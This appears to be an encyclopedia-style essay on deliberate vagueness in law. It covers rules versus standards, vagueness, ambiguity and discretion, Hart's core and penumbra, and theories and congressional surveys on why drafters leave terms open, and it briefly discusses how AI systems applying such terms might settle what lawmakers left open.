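# Deliberate vagueness in law and what happens when AI applies it

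## Rules, standards and open terms in law

Deliberate vagueness in law is the practice of leaving part of a legal text's content for others to settle when lawmakers could have been more precise. A statute may forbid "unreasonable" delay, or let an official extend a deadline for "good cause", and someone else must then decide what those words require in each dispute. For most of legal history, judges, jurors and officials made these decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine that applies such words would close what lawmakers meant to leave open, and whether that would be a loss. The disagreement rests on a few concepts from legal theory and the philosophy of language, most of which a single traffic law can illustrate.

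### Rules and standards

In the 1990s, the US state of Montana regulated car speeds in two ways within one section of its code, *Speed restrictions* (Montana Code Annotated, 1997). At night, drivers outside town could go no faster than 55 miles per hour, or 65 on completed stretches of interstate highway. During the day, there was no numerical limit outside urban districts. Drivers had to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead.

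The night limit is a *rule*, a legal norm whose content lawmakers have mostly fixed before anyone acts. Once a court knows how fast the car was going, it has little left to decide. The daytime duty is a *standard*, a legal norm that gets most of its content when people apply it, here a patrol officer and then perhaps a jury. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, based the distinction on when a law gets its content and kept it separate from whether the law is simple or complex, so even forty pages of tax tables can be a rule.

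The difference between rules and standards mattered in the case of Rudy Stanko, a driver in Montana. In March 1996 a patrol officer followed him for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry and nearly empty road, and gave him a ticket. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable given the hills, curves and frost damage, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's Attorney General could not name a speed either, and told the judges that it would depend on the conditions and that the legislature had not supplied a number. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the majority of the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed clause as too vague for a criminal offence. The majority reasoned that drivers could not know when they were breaking it, and that it left the question of "how fast is too fast" to police officers, judges and juries, case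 by case. The vote was four to three, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an article from the local radio station KMPT, and the legislature adopted numerical limits the next year. The court left Montana's laws on careless and reckless driving in place, although those are standards too.

Most laws fall somewhere between a rule like Montana's night limit and a standard like its daytime duty. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) treats rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum, and Montana's section contains several devices that fall in between. Its list of *factors* (traffic, brakes, weight and so on) narrows what a driver or jury must consider, though the court complained that nobody had said how to weigh one factor against another. The night limits work partly as *presumptions*, since a driver doing 50 is within the law unless a "special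 hazard" calls for a lower speed. The section also has a *list of situations*, including curves, hill crests and railway crossings, in which drivers must slow to an "appropriate" speed, but it doesn't specify that speed.

Laws also move along the spectrum after their enactment. Clermont (2020) pointed out in *Rules, Standards, and Such* that standards turn into rules as precedents pile up, and rules turn into standards as courts add exceptions. One example is the American federal rule that judges should let a party amend its pleadings "when justice so requires". The wording is very open, but early in a lawsuit it works almost like a rule, because judges routinely allow prompt amendments to avoid reversal on appeal. Clermont concluded that the distinction between rules and standards is itself vague, and preferred to sort laws by whether their conditions are yes-or-no questions or matters of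 degree. This is a strong objection to classifying every law as either a rule or a standard. It is a weaker objection to asking how much of a law's content was still unsettled when people acted, since that question allows for degrees.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and discretion

An *open term* is a legal word or phrase that can defensibly be applied in more than one way. Terms can be open for different reasons, and some words that look open are merely broad. The Montana section contains an example phrase for each case.

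"Reasonable and proper" is *vague*, meaning that it has one meaning with unclear boundaries, so some cases are borderline. On an empty, dry highway, 30 miles per hour is clearly reasonable and 150 is clearly not. For some speeds in between, a person could know every fact about the car and the road and still be unable to say. A borderline case therefore differs from ordinary ignorance, which more facts would resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* adapts an ancient puzzle to make the same point. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. Repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that no tyre is ever bald, so nobody could break a law against driving on bald tyres.

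Legislators rarely use the word "bald" in laws about tyres, however. They either set a minimum tread depth or cover the matter with a broad ban on careless driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the vague words lawmakers do use tend to be evaluative, such as "reasonable care" or "due process". To apply "reasonable care", a judge must decide how much care drivers owe one another, and measuring the tyre cannot answer that question.

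"Grade" is *ambiguous*, meaning it has two or more distinct meanings. In "grade and width of highway" it means slope, while in "railway grade crossing" it refers to a place where road and track meet at the same level. There are no borderline cases between the two, and here the reader can tell from the neighbouring words which is meant. Ambiguity makes a term open only where the context doesn't settle which meaning applies.

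"A vehicle of any character" is *general*: it covers a wide variety of things, from motorcycles to hay wagons. Generality and vagueness often occur together, but Lanius shows in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* that they are logically independent. The phrase "at least 18 years old", from the American rule on who may serve court papers, applies to billions of people but has almost no borderline cases. In everyday speech, people use "vague" for both. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer about two children "both of whom were over 21", and hearing that this was too vague. The answer was not borderline, but it was too general for the officer, who needed exact ages because some children could stay insured until they turned 26.

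Finally, the words "may be altered by" give the state's transportation commission and local authorities *discretion* over the speed limits, within bounds that other sections set. Discretion is authority to choose among outcomes that the law permits. It does not require vagueness, since a limit of 55 and the 45 that might replace it are both precise.

Legal philosophers have long disputed whether vagueness always brings discretion with it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the law leaves at least some borderline cases unsettled, so the judge has to choose. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered that there is virtually always a right answer, however hard it may be to find. If Dworkin was right, a judge who rules on whether 85 was reasonable is looking for an answer that already exists, and a sufficiently good machine might find it too. On Hart's view, someone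 is choosing the answer, and it matters who. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that a theory of vagueness cannot settle the dispute, though philosophers have sometimes hoped one would. Silk's reason is that even a person who believes every vague word has a sharp but unknowable boundary may hold that the law permits a judge to decide either way near it.

### Core and penumbra

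Hart's account of why legal terms are open, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is still the usual starting point. He gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He argues that a general word has a *core* of settled meaning, surrounded by a *penumbra* of debatable cases.

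The argument starts from the claim that people could not communicate with general words unless each word had some standard instance that nobody doubts. But invention and nature keep producing things that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Neither the word nor the facts settle how to classify these things. Logic doesn't either, because it only lets us work out what follows once we have decided, for example, that a toy car is a vehicle. So "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". The decision can still be rational, but its reasons have to come from some idea of what the rule ought to achieve. Silk discusses two cases from Soames in which it is unclear whether a skateboard counts as a vehicle. If the town banned vehicles to reduce pollution, a judge has good reason to allow the skateboard, but if it banned them to prevent accidents on crowded paths, the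 judge has good reason to keep it out.

Hart also described how a judge might decide such a case badly. The judge might overlook the choice of meanings, or pretend not to see it, and adopt the first meaning that comes to mind or one from another area of law. Or the judge might treat some features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) as a definition. That would ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, regardless of the ban's purpose. Hart doubted that many real judges had ever been so mechanical. A judge who sticks to the obvious meaning of a criminal statute may be doing so deliberately, out of fairness to the accused.

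The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged the idea that a rule has a settled core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined a military truck from the Second World War mounted on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a standard example of a vehicle, yet it is far from clear that the park's ban on vehicles applies to this one. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, interprets Fuller as claiming that the language of a rule never determines a legal outcome by itself. If so, even easy cases depend on the rule's purpose, and they are easy only because its wording and purpose support the same result.

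In the English case *Garner v Burr*, from the early 1950s, a man pulled a chicken coop on iron wheels along a public road, where the law required pneumatic tyres on every "vehicle". The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle and that he had to be convicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that everyone involved knew what the word means. The magistrates gave more weight to certainty in criminal law, while the appeal judges gave more weight to protecting road surfaces.

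### When vagueness is deliberate

Presumably no member of Parliament had thought about chicken coops. The openness of "vehicle" in that case was accidental, the result of applying an ordinary noun to an unusual object, and much openness in law arises this way. All concepts in natural language are somewhat vague, as Clermont notes, so every statute contains some vagueness whatever its drafters intended. Legislators can reduce it (Montana's defined "daytime" to the half-hour) but cannot eliminate it. Gaps also appear as the world changes, for example when a new kind of scooter appears decades after a law was written. Other provisions are unclear because of drafting mistakes, such as a missing "not" or a reference to the wrong section.

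Vagueness is *deliberate* when lawmakers choose it, or knowingly leave it in, even though they could be more precise. They may do so to save time, to keep a coalition together or to hand the question to someone better placed to answer it. Lawyers call it *delegation* when lawmakers leave part of a law's content for a court, an agency or another body to settle.

The text of a law seldom proves that its vagueness was deliberate, so readers usually have to infer it. The inference is fairly safe for Montana's speed limit. The legislators who wrote "reasonable and proper" for the day wrote "55" for the night a few lines further down, and the state had been under a national limit of 55 mph for some two decades before it returned to its old wording in 1995. Courts also use deliberate vagueness in their orders. Lanius suggests that the US Supreme Court presumably chose the phrase "with all deliberate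 speed" for its vagueness when it told segregated school districts to admit Black pupils, though this too is an inference.

The civil codes of continental Europe contain an especially broad form of deliberate vagueness, the *general clause*, which applies a value such as good faith across a whole field of law without listing conditions. The single sentence of Section 242 of the German Civil Code obliges debtors to perform as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice. In November 1923, after inflation had made the paper mark worthless, Germany's highest civil court relied on this sentence to hold that a mortgage lender need not accept repayment in paper marks. The drafters of the code, which took effect in 1900, had not planned for hyperinflation, but they had left a clause wide enough for a later court to deal with it.

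### What a machine can do with an open term

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists general clauses such as "reasonableness" among the main difficulties for AI in judging. It also distinguishes using AI to widen access to justice from using it to assist or automate legal decisions. This distinction gives AI three possible roles. It can *advise a person*, such as a driver who asks a chatbot whether 85 is a reasonable speed on a given road. It can *assist a decision-maker*, such as a judge who asks for a draft or a second view and then rules. Or it can *decide*, as when a system issues a fine that takes effect without anyone judging the case.

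An adviser can answer "it depends", as Montana's Attorney General did, but a court cannot. Linna and Linna stress that judges must deliver a judgment even when the law is unclear. Whether an AI assists or decides also depends on what people do in practice. An official who signs every output without reading it has left the decision to the AI, even if their formal role is to decide.

Machines also differ in how they reach an answer. A *rule-coded program* follows if-then conditions that people wrote in advance, so somebody must turn "reasonable" into conditions before the program can run, or leave that step to a human user. A *predictive model* uses the recorded features and outcomes of past cases to calculate how a new case is likely to come out. A *large language model* (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates its reply to a prompt piece by piece, according to what is likely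 to come next. It can therefore give a fluent answer about "reasonable" speed even though nobody has defined the word for it. This leads to the worry about *ambiguity collapse*, in which a model gives one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones.

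## Legal theory on why lawmakers choose vague terms

When a language model settles on one reading of a vague term, something is lost only if the vagueness was worth having. Legal theorists have given five main reasons why it might be. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, they cannot always agree, vague duties make people think, precise lines are easy to evade, and people without lawyers may find vague standards easier to predict than precise rules. Critics reply that vague laws give citizens too little notice and officials too much power, and some philosophers doubt that vagueness itself produces the benefits its defenders claim.

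### Limited foresight

Hart set out the best-known reason in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers cannot know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, which leaves their aims unsettled. In Hart's example, a council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that peace and quiet matter more than the convenience of motorists. It has not decided whether they matter more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars, because nobody had toy cars in mind. If the wording settles that case anyway, the council has settled it "in the dark". Hart concluded that lawmakers should leave some questions to an official who can see the actual case.

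Hart thought that lawmakers could provide for everything in advance, and judges could apply the law mechanically, if the world had a finite number of features and lawmakers knew them all. Even then, someone would have to choose an outcome for each possible case. With better forecasts, lawmakers would know which conflicts to expect, but they would still have to decide which interest should give way.

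The argument does not justify vagueness everywhere. Hart observed that the law can forbid killing by a rule because very few circumstances change how people regard a killing, and lawmakers can list the exceptions, such as self-defence. A rule for taking care is harder to write because the right precautions depend on the circumstances. "Stop, look and listen" is usually good advice where there is traffic, but following it could kill a passenger who is bleeding to death on the way to hospital, and elsewhere it would be useless or insufficient.

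The US Supreme Court once tried to set something close to a rule for the care drivers must take at railway crossings. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was coming had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Court largely abandoned this requirement. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that drivers rarely get out, that they often learn nothing by doing so, and that a hidden train may reach the crossing by the time they are driving again.

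It follows from Hart's premises that someone should decide later, but not that a court should decide after the driver has acted. A legislature can instead enact a precise rule and amend it when it works badly, or it can hand the subject to specialists. Hart described a version of the second option, in which lawmakers require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and postpone penalties until an agency has held hearings and specified what counts as fair. He thought the standard of care suits cases where nobody can specify the right actions in advance, but the situations are familiar enough for ordinary people to judge. For Kaplow, the choice depends on cost, because detailed rules are expensive to write and are worth the expense only if similar cases are common.

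### Political compromise

Lawmakers may foresee a question and still be unable to agree on the answer. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who disagree deeply can make law together. They may agree on a result for different reasons, as when one person wants to protect an endangered species because it is useful to humans and another out of duty to animals. They may also accept a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases.

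Legislators have a reason to write vaguely when they agree that a practice should be regulated but disagree about where the limit should be. A bill needs a majority, and a precise limit would lose some of their votes. Vague wording lets them all vote for a bill that regulates at least the cases they agree on.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 contains a well-known example. If an employer's hiring test excludes a much larger share of one racial group than of another, the employer may defend it as "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". How necessary the test had to be was one of the most disputed questions in the bill's history. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a bill that defined business necessity. The 1991 Act left the term undefined and referred to the concepts in earlier Supreme Court decisions, which were not all consistent. Congress also told courts to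 consult only one short memorandum as legislative history on the point, and that memorandum referred to the same decisions. Congressional drafters have said in interviews that they sometimes leave terms unclear to get a bill passed.

The parties to such bargains may not have agreed on much. If both sides vote for "business necessity" because each expects the courts to adopt its reading, they have agreed to gamble, and one of them will lose to judges whom voters cannot remove. Sunstein's defence of modest agreements in the courts is a partial answer to this objection. When judges decide one case at a time, on narrow grounds, the losing side loses only that case and can keep arguing in the next. This helps only if whoever applies the term settles its meaning gradually.

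### Moral learning

On both of these accounts, lawmakers put up with vagueness because they cannot do better. Shiffrin, in *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (2010), defends it as a benefit in itself. People can often comply with a bright-line rule by rote, but those who sincerely try to comply with a duty of "good faith" or "due care" must work out for themselves what it requires wherever precedent gives no answer. This exercises their moral judgment, which Shiffrin compares to a muscle that weakens without use. She argues that there is reason for laws to require such judgment because decent dealings between people and a working democracy both depend on it.

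Shiffrin opens with the Shared Space movement in road design, founded by the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman. Its designs remove signs, road markings, kerbs and sometimes traffic lights, on the theory that drivers who rely on them stop paying attention to other people. Shiffrin reports that in European villages that took out markings, signs and road humps, traffic slowed and accidents became less severe. Experiments in denser areas, including parts of London, had similar results. She infers that drivers may be more thoughtful in applying the general duty to drive safely when they have fewer specific instructions.

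The evidence available to her in 2010 came largely from promoters of these designs and from newspaper reports. The schemes changed the road's layout as well as its rules, so it is hard to say what slowed the traffic. In 2018 the British government asked councils to pause new schemes that put vehicles and pedestrians on one level surface, because of concerns about blind and partially sighted people. Arrangements that depend on mutual attention can work badly for people who cannot take part on equal terms. Shiffrin calls the example only partly illustrative, since the thinking that makes people drive more safely does not deepen their moral character.

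American harassment law is closer to what Shiffrin has in mind. Employers must protect their staff from a "hostile" atmosphere, and because that word is vague, employees have grounds to ask colleagues and managers which jokes are friendly and which are offensive. Shiffrin concedes that these conversations can be maddening, but citizens use them to produce what she calls "the first draft" of legal interpretation. Courts may rely on it later when they ask how a reasonable person would have behaved.

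People might avoid this thinking by predicting what a court would do. Shiffrin replies that predicting how others will apply a moral word in good faith often involves looking for the right answer oneself. Judges and jurors also can't rely on such predictions, because they make the decision themselves. She doesn't recommend standards where people predictably judge badly. For example, she would set the age of sexual consent by a rule, because desire can distort a person's judgment of whether a partner is mature enough.

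In *Calculating the Standard Error*, a published reply to Shiffrin, Sheppard argues that a rule can induce more deliberation than a standard when the rule conflicts with another norm. For example, a driver with a badly injured passenger on a road with a 55 mph limit knows what the rule requires but faces a hard moral question about whether to break it. Under Montana's daytime standard, the same driver could have treated the emergency as one more factor that made a high speed reasonable.

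Sheppard also thinks it matters whether a norm is a command or an ideal, and an experiment on charitable giving provides some support for this view. In *Evaluating Norms*, Sheppard and Cushman (2010) had Harvard Law School students play a dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much of it to give away. The instructions either commanded or encouraged giving, and they contained either a moral standard or a numerical minimum. Players gave less when the moral standard was mandatory than when it was an aspiration. A mandatory minimum raised giving to the level under the aspirational standard only when the minimum was very high. The experiment measured generosity, so it cannot show how much players deliberated, but it suggests that a legal command in moral language may displace some of the motives Shiffrin hopes to strengthen.

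### Evasion

Some people want to profit as much as they can from harmful conduct without breaking the law. A precise definition shows them where to stop, or how to redesign the conduct to fall outside it. If the definition is vague, they cannot be sure that borderline conduct is legal, and the cautious ones will avoid it.

Raban's *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* (2010) discusses California's unfair competition law, which prohibits any "unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". In 1962, defendants in a criminal case argued that these words were too uncertain to be constitutional. A California court upheld them because nobody could list every trick that dishonest traders might invent. It quoted the US Supreme Court, which had taken the point from a congressional report: "There is no limit to human inventiveness in this field." Even if legislators defined every known unfair practice,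 they would immediately have to start again to cover new ones.

Lawmakers can also back up precise rules with a vague standard. British tax law consists largely of detailed rules, and advisers have long designed transactions to exploit the gaps between them. Since 2013, a standard called the general anti-abuse rule has let the tax authority cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

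The uncertainty that deters a swindler also deters honest people. A trader who is unsure whether a new kind of discount is "unfair" may drop it, even if customers would have benefited. Dishonest people can also exploit vague words as well as precise ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are inventive at reading laws to suit their own interests, and a well-funded defendant can pay someone to argue that almost anything was reasonable. Vague terms therefore prevent evasion only if the person who applies them can tell a new form of an old fraud from a harmless innovation.

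### Predictability for people without lawyers

Raban argues that vague standards do not reduce certainty in many areas of law, although many defenders of such standards accept that they do. On this account, scholars have confused two kinds of prediction. A lawyer who already knows the facts of a dispute predicts how a court will apply the law to them, which a bright-line rule makes easy. A person who signs a contract or buys insurance predicts what they will owe and what others will owe them, usually without having read the law, so they rely on social and commercial norms, which are often vague themselves. A legal standard that follows those norms will surprise them less than a precise rule that departs from them.

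Raban's clearest example is a Michigan statute that lets policyholders who sue their insurer recover only losses from the year before the lawsuit. In *Devillers v. Auto Club Insurance Association* (2005), the insurer had corresponded with a customer for two years before refusing the claim. The Michigan Supreme Court applied the text literally, reasoning that citizens should be able to rely on the words of statutes, and denied recovery for the older losses. To recover those losses, the customer would have had to sue before knowing there was a reason to.

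A 1968 California contract case illustrates a similar point. A contractor replacing the cover of a steam turbine had agreed to pay for "injury to property" arising from the work, and a piece of metal fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that both sides had meant only third parties' property. Under the traditional rule, a court ignores such evidence if the words of the contract are clear. The California Supreme Court admitted it under a vaguer test, which asks whether the words could reasonably bear the meaning that the evidence supports. Commentators condemned the decision as a blow to commercial certainty. Raban answers that if both companies did understand the clause that way, the literal reading would have gone against what both had predicted.

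Defenders of the traditional rule can accept a few such cases and still argue that literal readings disappoint fewer people overall. Raban replies that they have no evidence for this. But Raban has not counted cases either, and argues mostly from a few examples in which a precise rule worked badly or would have. Raban also assumes that the people affected have the same expectations. Rudy Stanko and the officer who followed him evidently had different ideas about a reasonable speed, and no standard could have matched both. Shiffrin recommends more specific rules where communities differ in this way, or where the law is meant to change what people expect of each other.

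### The case against vague laws

The oldest complaint about vague laws is that they don't give people enough notice of what is required. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people are free from state coercion only if they can foresee when the state will use it. He saw the spread of words like "fair" and "reasonable" in legislation as a sign that the rule of law was declining. The problem is worst in borderline cases, because if the law did not settle a case before the judge ruled, the judge may be holding someone to a duty that did not clearly exist when they acted.

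The philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1994) answered part of this complaint in *Vagueness in law and language*. He argued that citizens need to know what the law requires, but not necessarily exactly how far they can go before breaking it. Shiffrin takes a similar view of penalties. Justice David Souter argued in 2008 that punitive damages should be predictable enough for even a "bad man" to weigh the stakes, but Shiffrin sees no reason why justice should require telling wrongdoers in advance what they would have to pay. She admits that the complaint is stronger when someone sincerely wants to comply and cannot find out what counts as a wrong.

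Arbitrary enforcement is a separate danger, because a vague law gives power to whoever enforces it. Shiffrin accepts that two juries may honestly reach different verdicts on similar facts, but she objects to verdicts that vary with race or class. She also cites Schauer's explanation that South Africa's constitution is unusually detailed because its drafters were reluctant to give discretion to police officers, prosecutors and judges, most of whom had held the same posts under apartheid. On this view, the right amount of vagueness depends on who will apply the law.

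Vagueness can also help legislators avoid blame. They can take credit for banning "unfair" practices and leave an agency or a court to tell a particular industry that it must change. Voters who dislike the result may then find it hard to tell who chose it. The criticism that legislators are avoiding blame is strongest for political compromises, where they knew what they disagreed about and had the authority to resolve it.

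In the United States, courts strike down a criminal law as unconstitutional under the *void-for-vagueness* doctrine if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. A court struck down Montana's speed clause on similar grounds.

*Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) concerned a Florida vagrancy ordinance that covered "habitual loafers", "common night walkers" and people "wandering or strolling around from place to place". Police had stopped a car on one of the city's main streets, arrested the two white women and two Black men inside, and charged them with "prowling by auto". The officers denied that the racial mixture in the car had influenced them. The US Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because it made innocent activities criminal and left the police free to choose whom to arrest.

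*Johnson v. United States* (2015) was about a federal law that imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to apply these words to an imagined typical version of the crime and ignore what the defendant had actually done. The Supreme Court had tried four times to explain how to do this before it held the clause void. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion did not cast doubt on the many laws that require a jury to decide whether someone's real conduct created a "substantial risk". This fits well with Hart's argument that a question should be left open because someone will later see the facts, since the clause in *Johnson* had judges answer the question without them.

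### Whether vagueness itself is useful

The philosopher Roy Sorensen raised a more basic doubt in *Vagueness Has No Function in Law* (2001). Sorensen meant vagueness in the strict sense, where no amount of inquiry could resolve a borderline case. Delegating a question makes sense when someone else is better placed to answer it, but nobody is well placed to answer a question of that kind. A judge who has to rule on one can only pretend to have found the answer. Sorensen thinks people who praise vague laws are usually praising something else, such as generality.

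Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replies that vagueness has to be compared with the precise alternatives, which can be arbitrary or even impossible to write. English law, for example, punishes carers who neglect a child in a way likely to cause "unnecessary suffering". A precise substitute might set the number of hours for which a parent may leave a child alone. Courts would then convict some careful parents of mature children, and the rule would miss most forms of neglect, which have nothing to do with hours. A vague standard avoids these problems, which makes its borderline cases worth accepting.

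Waldron values the arguments that such words provoke, because disputes about whether a punishment is "inhuman" or "degrading", for example, can improve moral debate even if they never end in a definition. Shiffrin agrees. But while Waldron would have people in these debates consult a moral sense that the community already shares, Shiffrin thinks they must also use their own critical judgment, since the shared view may be mistaken or may not yet exist.

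The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson accepts part of Sorensen's criticism. He argues that Endicott and Waldron credit vagueness with benefits that come from a closely related feature of the same words. Whether a parent has neglected a child depends on food, warmth, supervision, affection and much else, which can't be added up on a common scale. Asgeirsson calls this feature *incommensurate multidimensionality*. It lets a judge apply one word to very different cases, but it also brings borderline cases.

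Part of the dispute depends on what vagueness is. *Vagueness and the Law* asks which of two theories can explain why some vagueness in law is useful. On one theory, vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can discover. On the other, they are only partly defined, and in some cases there is no fact about whether they apply. Sorensen's charge that judges pretend is most convincing if the boundaries exist but are hidden. If a word is only partly defined, a judge can openly complete the definition, so it makes sense again for lawmakers to delegate.

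Sorensen's and Asgeirsson's arguments also help to show what the law might lose if a program applied it. A program could break ties between nearly identical borderline cases with very little loss, but replacing "neglect" with a count of hours would remove what makes the word useful, even if the program applied the count with perfect consistency.

### What the reasons require of whoever applies the law

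Each reason for vagueness holds only if the people or machines that apply the law use that vagueness in a particular way. A machine may meet one of these requirements but not another.

- Where lawmakers could not foresee the cases, the decision-maker has to notice relevant facts that nobody listed in advance and choose between the interests that conflict. A system that receives only the boxes ticked on a form cannot notice anything else, however well it handles familiar cases.
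- A compromise requires a decision-maker whose authority both sides accept, and who settles the disputed question gradually enough for the losing side to keep arguing. Giving every case the same answer from the first day would satisfy consistency and end the compromise.
- For moral learning, citizens have to do some of the thinking themselves, and courts have to be open to their reasons. Even an accurate chatbot could undermine this purpose, because a person who simply accepts its answer has nothing left to work out.
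- To prevent evasion, the decision-maker must look past the form of a transaction to its effects, without revealing exactly where the limit lies. If anyone could submit slightly different versions of a scheme to a program until one passed, the program would mark the line that lawmakers had declined to draw.
- Raban's argument requires knowledge of what the people concerned expect of each other. A language model may have learned the customs of a large industry from its training text, but it would need evidence to know what two companies privately understood about a turbine.
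- The objections to vague laws add requirements of their own: similar treatment of similar cases, reasons that the affected person can contest, and someone who answers for the decision. A machine might well treat people more evenly than the Jacksonville police did and still leave nobody accountable for the result.

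## What people who draft statutes say about deliberate vagueness

Legal theorists mostly infer lawmakers' reasons for vague wording from the benefits it can bring. A few American researchers have instead asked the people who write federal statutes. Nourse and Schacter (2002), in *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, interviewed people who drafted bills for the Senate Judiciary Committee. They found that staff, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the laws, rather than the senators. These drafters generally knew the rules judges use to interpret statutes but did not apply them systematically. People in the Senate cared more about getting something done and reaching agreement than about producing the clear text that judges want. This fits the theory that vagueness helps legislators compromise, but the evidence comes from a single committee.

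### The survey of congressional staff

Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, put the question to a much larger group. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they interviewed 137 congressional staff members and asked each the same 171 questions. Of the staff members, about nine in ten were lawyers; 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 in nonpartisan posts, mostly in the House and Senate offices of professional drafters. Respondents could explain any answer, and they made more than 4,000 comments.

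Almost all respondents agreed that ambiguity can result from the need for consensus (99%), the complexity of the issue (93%), lack of time (92%) and a wish to let an agency decide (91%). Fewer (77%) said that drafters sometimes do not know the best answer. Respondents could agree with every reason, so the percentages do not show how often each one leads to ambiguity.

Gluck and Bressman also asked which gaps drafters intend agencies to fill.

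| Kind of gap | Staff who said drafters intend agencies to fill it |
|---|---|
| Details of implementation | 99% |
| Matters within the agency's expertise | 93% |
| Questions of major economic significance | 38% |
| Questions of major political significance | 33% |
| Major policy questions | 28% |

Many respondents felt that Congress had a duty to settle the big questions itself, though some admitted it could not always do so. "But sometimes you have to punt," one said. Legislators are likely to disagree most about the big questions, so drafters probably leave some gaps because they cannot resolve the disagreement, without ever meaning for an agency to fill them.

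Drafters also considered who would apply the text. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, from a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts at that time accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. Of the staff, 82% knew the doctrine by name and 58% said it played a role in their drafting. Thirty-two respondents said it led them to write in more detail when they wanted to control an agency, while nine said it reassured them when they could not make a text clearer. One respondent recalled that drafters of a 2008 law on consumer product safety left little ambiguity because they knew of problems at the agency concerned. Schauer says the drafters of South Africa's constitution were specific for a similar reason.

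### The view from the agencies

For *Inside agency statutory interpretation*, Walker asked many of the same questions of the officials who receive these statutes. In 2013, Walker sent a survey to 411 people who drafted regulations at nine federal departments and agencies, and 128 answered.

Congress can use a bill's *legislative history* (the committee reports, debates and other records that accompany it) to explain a gap in the statute. In Walker's survey, 54% of agency drafters agreed that one purpose of these records is to show that an ambiguity is deliberate, compared with 55% of congressional staff. But 94% of the staff thought the records were meant to shape how agencies interpret deliberate ambiguities, while 65% of agency drafters did. Congress may therefore be giving agencies guidance that some of their drafters do not recognise.

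One official who had drafted both statutes and regulations called it "often naive" to think that Congress creates ambiguities for agencies to interpret. In this official's experience, many ambiguities were compromises, and probably most arose because drafters had not anticipated a problem. This is one person's comment, but few people have done both jobs.

*Lawmaking Within Federal Agencies and Without Judicial Review* (Walker, 2017) reported that virtually all the agency drafters thought Congress meant agencies to resolve ambiguities about implementation details and their own field of expertise. Like the congressional staff, the drafters were less sure that Congress meant agencies to resolve major questions. About two in five agreed or strongly agreed that an agency interprets statutes more aggressively when it is confident that courts will defer to it, and a similar share somewhat agreed.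 Agency officials are not neutral about what Congress intended, because their agencies gain power when a gap in a statute counts as a delegation.

### Manning's objection

Manning, in *Inside Congress's Mind*, accepts the congressional survey as evidence about staff but denies that it shows what Congress intended, because staff have no power to enact laws. Manning imagines that the committee that wrote the final draft of the US Constitution had private conventions for using words. Few people would let those conventions determine what the Constitution means without asking whether the people who ratified it shared them.

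Manning also doubts that a legislature's intention is a fact anyone could discover. An outline by policy staff, a committee report and the text of the statute may describe slightly different bargains. Deciding which of them counts as the decision of Congress depends on a view about how a democracy should make law.

The objection on delegation is that respondents named many relevant factors but did not rank them. If 60% of drafters would keep major questions away from agencies and 40% would not, a court cannot tell which kind of drafter wrote a given clause. Manning adds that the survey asked whether drafters meant agencies to fill gaps, but not whether they would prefer an agency or a court to do so. Courts usually face the second question, because either an agency or a court has to fill the gap.

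Gluck and Bressman themselves call a single congressional intent a fiction. They can reply that judges defend many rules of interpretation with claims about how Congress drafts, and that drafters can confirm or contradict those claims. A judge may still defend a rule on other grounds, such as making the law more coherent, but must then argue for them openly. The study also partly answers the question left out of the survey. In its second part, Bressman and Gluck reported that staff saw themselves in conversation mainly with agencies, and Manning acknowledges that many staff were reluctant to delegate to courts.

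Manning's objection is convincing against using these percentages to interpret a particular clause, but much weaker against using them to test theories about why vague laws exist, because those theories depend partly on drafters' habits.

### Why the cause of a gap matters

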